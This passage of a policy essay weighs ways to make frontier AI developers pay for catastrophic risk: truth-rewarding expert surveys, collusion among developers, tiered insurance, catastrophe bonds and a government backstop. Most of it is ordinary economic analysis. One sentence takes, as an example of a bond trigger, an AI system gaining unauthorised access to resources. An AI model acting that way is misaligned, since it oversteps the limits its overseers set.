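| No | 80% | 70% | −0.13 | −$1,335 |

A second score rewards accurate predictions, and the agency could add a flat payment so that nobody ends up owing money.

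The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has found a danger in the model expects more colleagues to have found it than the rest of the group expects. The expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "yes", and so does best by answering "yes". This holds only if the expert believes most of the others will answer honestly too.

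The rule measures surprising agreement rather than accuracy, so experts who share a mistake can earn as much as experts who are right. Trout cites tests whose results fit the theory but wants more.

### Collusion and exaggeration

Developers have a much stronger reason to lie than other experts do. If falsely answering "no" could save a developer $50 million, a payment of a few thousand dollars won't keep it honest. Trout suggests making the payments far larger or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

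Under the second option, a developer's answers affect only its rivals' fees. Five developers could agree to call one another safe, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising the others' fees. Trout counts this as a defence against collusion, but the same incentive rewards developers for exaggerating their rivals' risks.

Suppose 17 independent experts put a developer's chance of a $10 billion disaster at 0.5%, and three rivals put it at 5%. If the agency takes the average, the fee rises from $50 million to $117.5 million. If it takes the median, the fee stays at $50 million, but the agency would ignore the three rivals even if they had spotted a real danger. Trout doesn't specify how to combine the estimates.

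Developers could still collude because the same few companies would take part in the survey every year. A developer that exaggerated a rival's risk in one survey could expect the rival to do the same in the next. Trout proposes heavy fines for colluders, rewards for whistleblowers and a survey in which independent experts are the vast majority of respondents. But as the experts' share grows, the survey draws less on what developers know about their own unreleased models.

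Trout would also stop participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because the rule depends on people predicting the answers from their own information. Publishing each year's results could cause the same problem the following year.

### A developer that can't pay, and where the fees go

If the riskiest firm in the three-developer example trained one model a year, its fee would be $200 million, the same as its risk-based premium for compulsory cover. The firm would again have good reason to buy the $18 million testing programme, provided the experts noticed the improvement.

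Trout doesn't say what happens if a developer can't afford the fee. The government could block the training run, which would make the fee work like a licence. It could also lend the developer the money or waive the fee, and a waiver would be worth most to the most dangerous developer.

Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes in the public interest rather than saving them for victims, so the government would have to borrow or raise taxes after a disaster. A rich country could do that for a $10 billion loss. As Trout notes, even governments couldn't pay damages for human extinction, so in that case the fee could only discourage the risk.

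Some of the money would match developers' own spending on safety research through a formula called quadratic financing:

project's total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, it adds $12 million. The formula favours research that many developers want, so a project that only the riskiest developer needed would get no match. A developer could cheat by sending its $4 million through four companies, and Trout accepts that the scheme would need protection against this.

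### Three tiers and a tower

By December 2025 Trout favoured a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers, with the government covering only the losses the mutual couldn't. Other proposals also use private money before public money.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme events. Risk-based premiums fit most naturally in the first tier, since private insurers would sell it. Stetler would also set eligibility criteria that change over time, so a dangerous developer might lose eligibility instead of paying higher premiums.

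Under the July 2026 plan by Trout and colleagues, the private sector would bear the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government would cover the excess. Insurers and a mutual would price the private layers using audits and tests. The government could help by giving them summary scores from classified tests of whether a model makes it easier to build biological weapons or hack computers. In return for its guarantee, the government could demand security measures, disclosure or a premium, but the plan doesn't commit it to charging riskier developers more.

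Trout and colleagues also suggest making the rest of the industry pay if an accident bankrupts the developer responsible. This would protect victims and give each developer a reason to worry about its most careless rival.

The proportions of the plan's tower are meant to be illustrative. CSIS describes the tower as roughly $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Even the first layer is more than some companies now have. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover.

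### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI.

The developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. The entity would hold investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. If no such disaster happened before the bond ended, they would get their money back.

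The hard part is defining the disaster that triggers payment. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims could wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release money sooner, but Leung and colleagues warn that this kind of trigger may not match the actual loss. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total. That avoids arguments about which developer was at fault, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to release it.

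Investors would want far more than their expected losses, because nobody knows the true odds. Reti and Weil use this formula:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

One proposal for AI catastrophe bonds assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Multiples on existing catastrophe bonds have ranged from about 2 to 5. On a $500 million bond with a 10% coupon, developers would pay $50 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $10 million.

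Reti and Weil would make riskier developers pay more by adding a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would grade developers' safety practices much as a credit rating grades borrowers. Suppose the index measured the risks in the three-developer example perfectly, investors used a multiple of 4 for everyone, and a $10 billion accident would use up a $1 billion bond.

| | Safest firm | Middle firm | Riskiest firm |
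|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss to investors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Coupon | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Yearly cost of a $1 billion bond | $5m | $25m | $100m |

If the riskiest firm halved its chance of an accident, its coupon would fall by $50 million, which would easily pay for the testing programme. A judgment-proof firm still wouldn't issue the bond voluntarily, but Reti and Weil say regulators could require developers to carry a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence.

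They expect the market to start small. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than half of a $10 billion loss.

### What investors don't know, and what they charge for it

Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about AI risk, because investors know far less than developers. Someone would still have to set standards, inspect developers and estimate their risks before a bond could go on sale. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators thought. The lack of buyers could just as easily mean that investors didn't understand the product.

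Investors may also avoid AI bonds because a disaster would probably lower AI share prices at the same time, whereas hurricanes rarely bring down the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though that would also cost money.

Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Suppose five developers each want $2 billion of cover and each has an independent 2% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss. Under the assumptions used earlier for the frontier mutual, a mutual with $2 billion on hand could cover all five, and each would pay about $58 million a year. Five separate bonds would tie up $10 billion, and at Reti and Weil's prices each developer would pay $200 million to $280 million. In return, victims could be sure the money existed even if all five developers had accidents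 in the same year. Bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an exercise for AI catastrophes, similar to one the US Treasury runs for terrorism, to give insurers and investors better information. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Most insurers in the terrorism programme have to take part, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

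The insurers' estimates would help the government and investors judge how much cover a disaster might require. But the insurers estimate only the cost of an event that the Treasury has assumed will happen. They don't estimate how likely it is or which developer is most likely to cause it, so their estimates alone couldn't be used to set a risk-based price.

### Who wants a government backstop

An earlier argument about a government backstop concerned loans rather than accidents. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief said she expected the government to help guarantee the financing of its data centres. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort", according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had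 nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

In 2026 the debate turned to liability. In July, Trout and colleagues called for a public layer above private cover, and by October unnamed industry officials had also asked for a liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times. In September, CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, because without data on losses it would be designing the scheme "in the dark". CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who decides. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because the insurers called the attack an act of war.

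The two proposals aren't fully independent. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private checks on AI systems, sponsored CSIS's research, and a Fathom employee helped write the July plan.

FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, asked the Treasury to back a programme for cyber insurance. Like the terrorism scheme, the programme would leave insurers with part of each loss, set a threshold and a cap for public payments, and let the government recover its money. These terms could suit AI too, but they wouldn't by themselves make a careless developer pay more than a careful one.

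Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies shouldn't get a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was opposing exemptions from liability, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. A backstop could keep developers liable and help them pay what they owe. But Bessent also argued that liability is the best safeguard, and a free backstop would weaken it.

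Abraham and Sharkey doubt that the government needs to provide reinsurance, because they expect the private market to grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. That is true only of the government's budget, because a free guarantee can encourage developers to take more risk from the day it begins.

R Street Institute's *Why a Federal Reinsurer Remains a Bad Idea* opposes a federal reinsurer for property, noting that traditional reinsurers have $805 billion of capital and that catastrophe bonds and similar products provide another $120 billion. The argument is weaker for AI because reinsurers and investors won't commit much of that money to a risk they can't estimate. Leung and colleagues conclude that a public backstop could cover larger losses than the alternatives but has the weakest political prospects in the near term.

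### Whether a backstop would subsidise the riskiest developer

Suppose each of the three developers must buy $500 million of private cover, the three share the next $2.5 billion of any loss equally, and the government pays the last $7 billion. Assume that the riskiest firm can pay its share of the $2.5 billion.

| Government layer | Safest firm | Middle firm | Riskiest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost | $7m | $35m | $140m |
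| Subsidy if the layer is free | $7m | $35m | $140m |
| Cross-subsidy under a flat fee of $60.7 million | pays $53.7m | pays $25.7m | receives $79.3m |
| Subsidy under a risk-based fee | none | none | none |

Critics who call state coverage of extreme losses a subsidy are right if the coverage is free, since the riskiest developer gets 77% of the benefit. Charging developers a flat fee would spare taxpayers the expense, but the two safer developers would then pay much of the cost of covering the riskiest one.

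Trout and colleagues reply that the government is already exposed to these losses, because it can't credibly promise to abandon victims or an important industry after a disaster. Without insurance, the riskiest firm would leave an expected $180 million a year in losses unpaid. If the government would have paid all of that anyway, even a free backstop saves taxpayers $40 million a year, because the private layers now cover losses first. If it would have paid only half, the free backstop costs taxpayers an extra $50 million a year, though victims receive far more.

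The reply can therefore justify a government backstop, but not a free one. If the backstop were free, the riskiest firm wouldn't buy the $18 million testing programme, because it would save only about $13 million a year on the two private layers. The free reinsurance in the earlier example had the same effect. With a risk-based government fee, the programme would save the firm another $70 million.

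That fee would be hard to set, because the top layer covers the rarest losses. It would also be hard to enforce. If the riskiest developer's business is worth $120 million a year, as in the earlier example, it can't afford a $140 million fee and has to close or become safer. A government that considered the developer important to national security might cut the fee instead, and taxpayers would then subsidise the developer most likely to cause the disaster.
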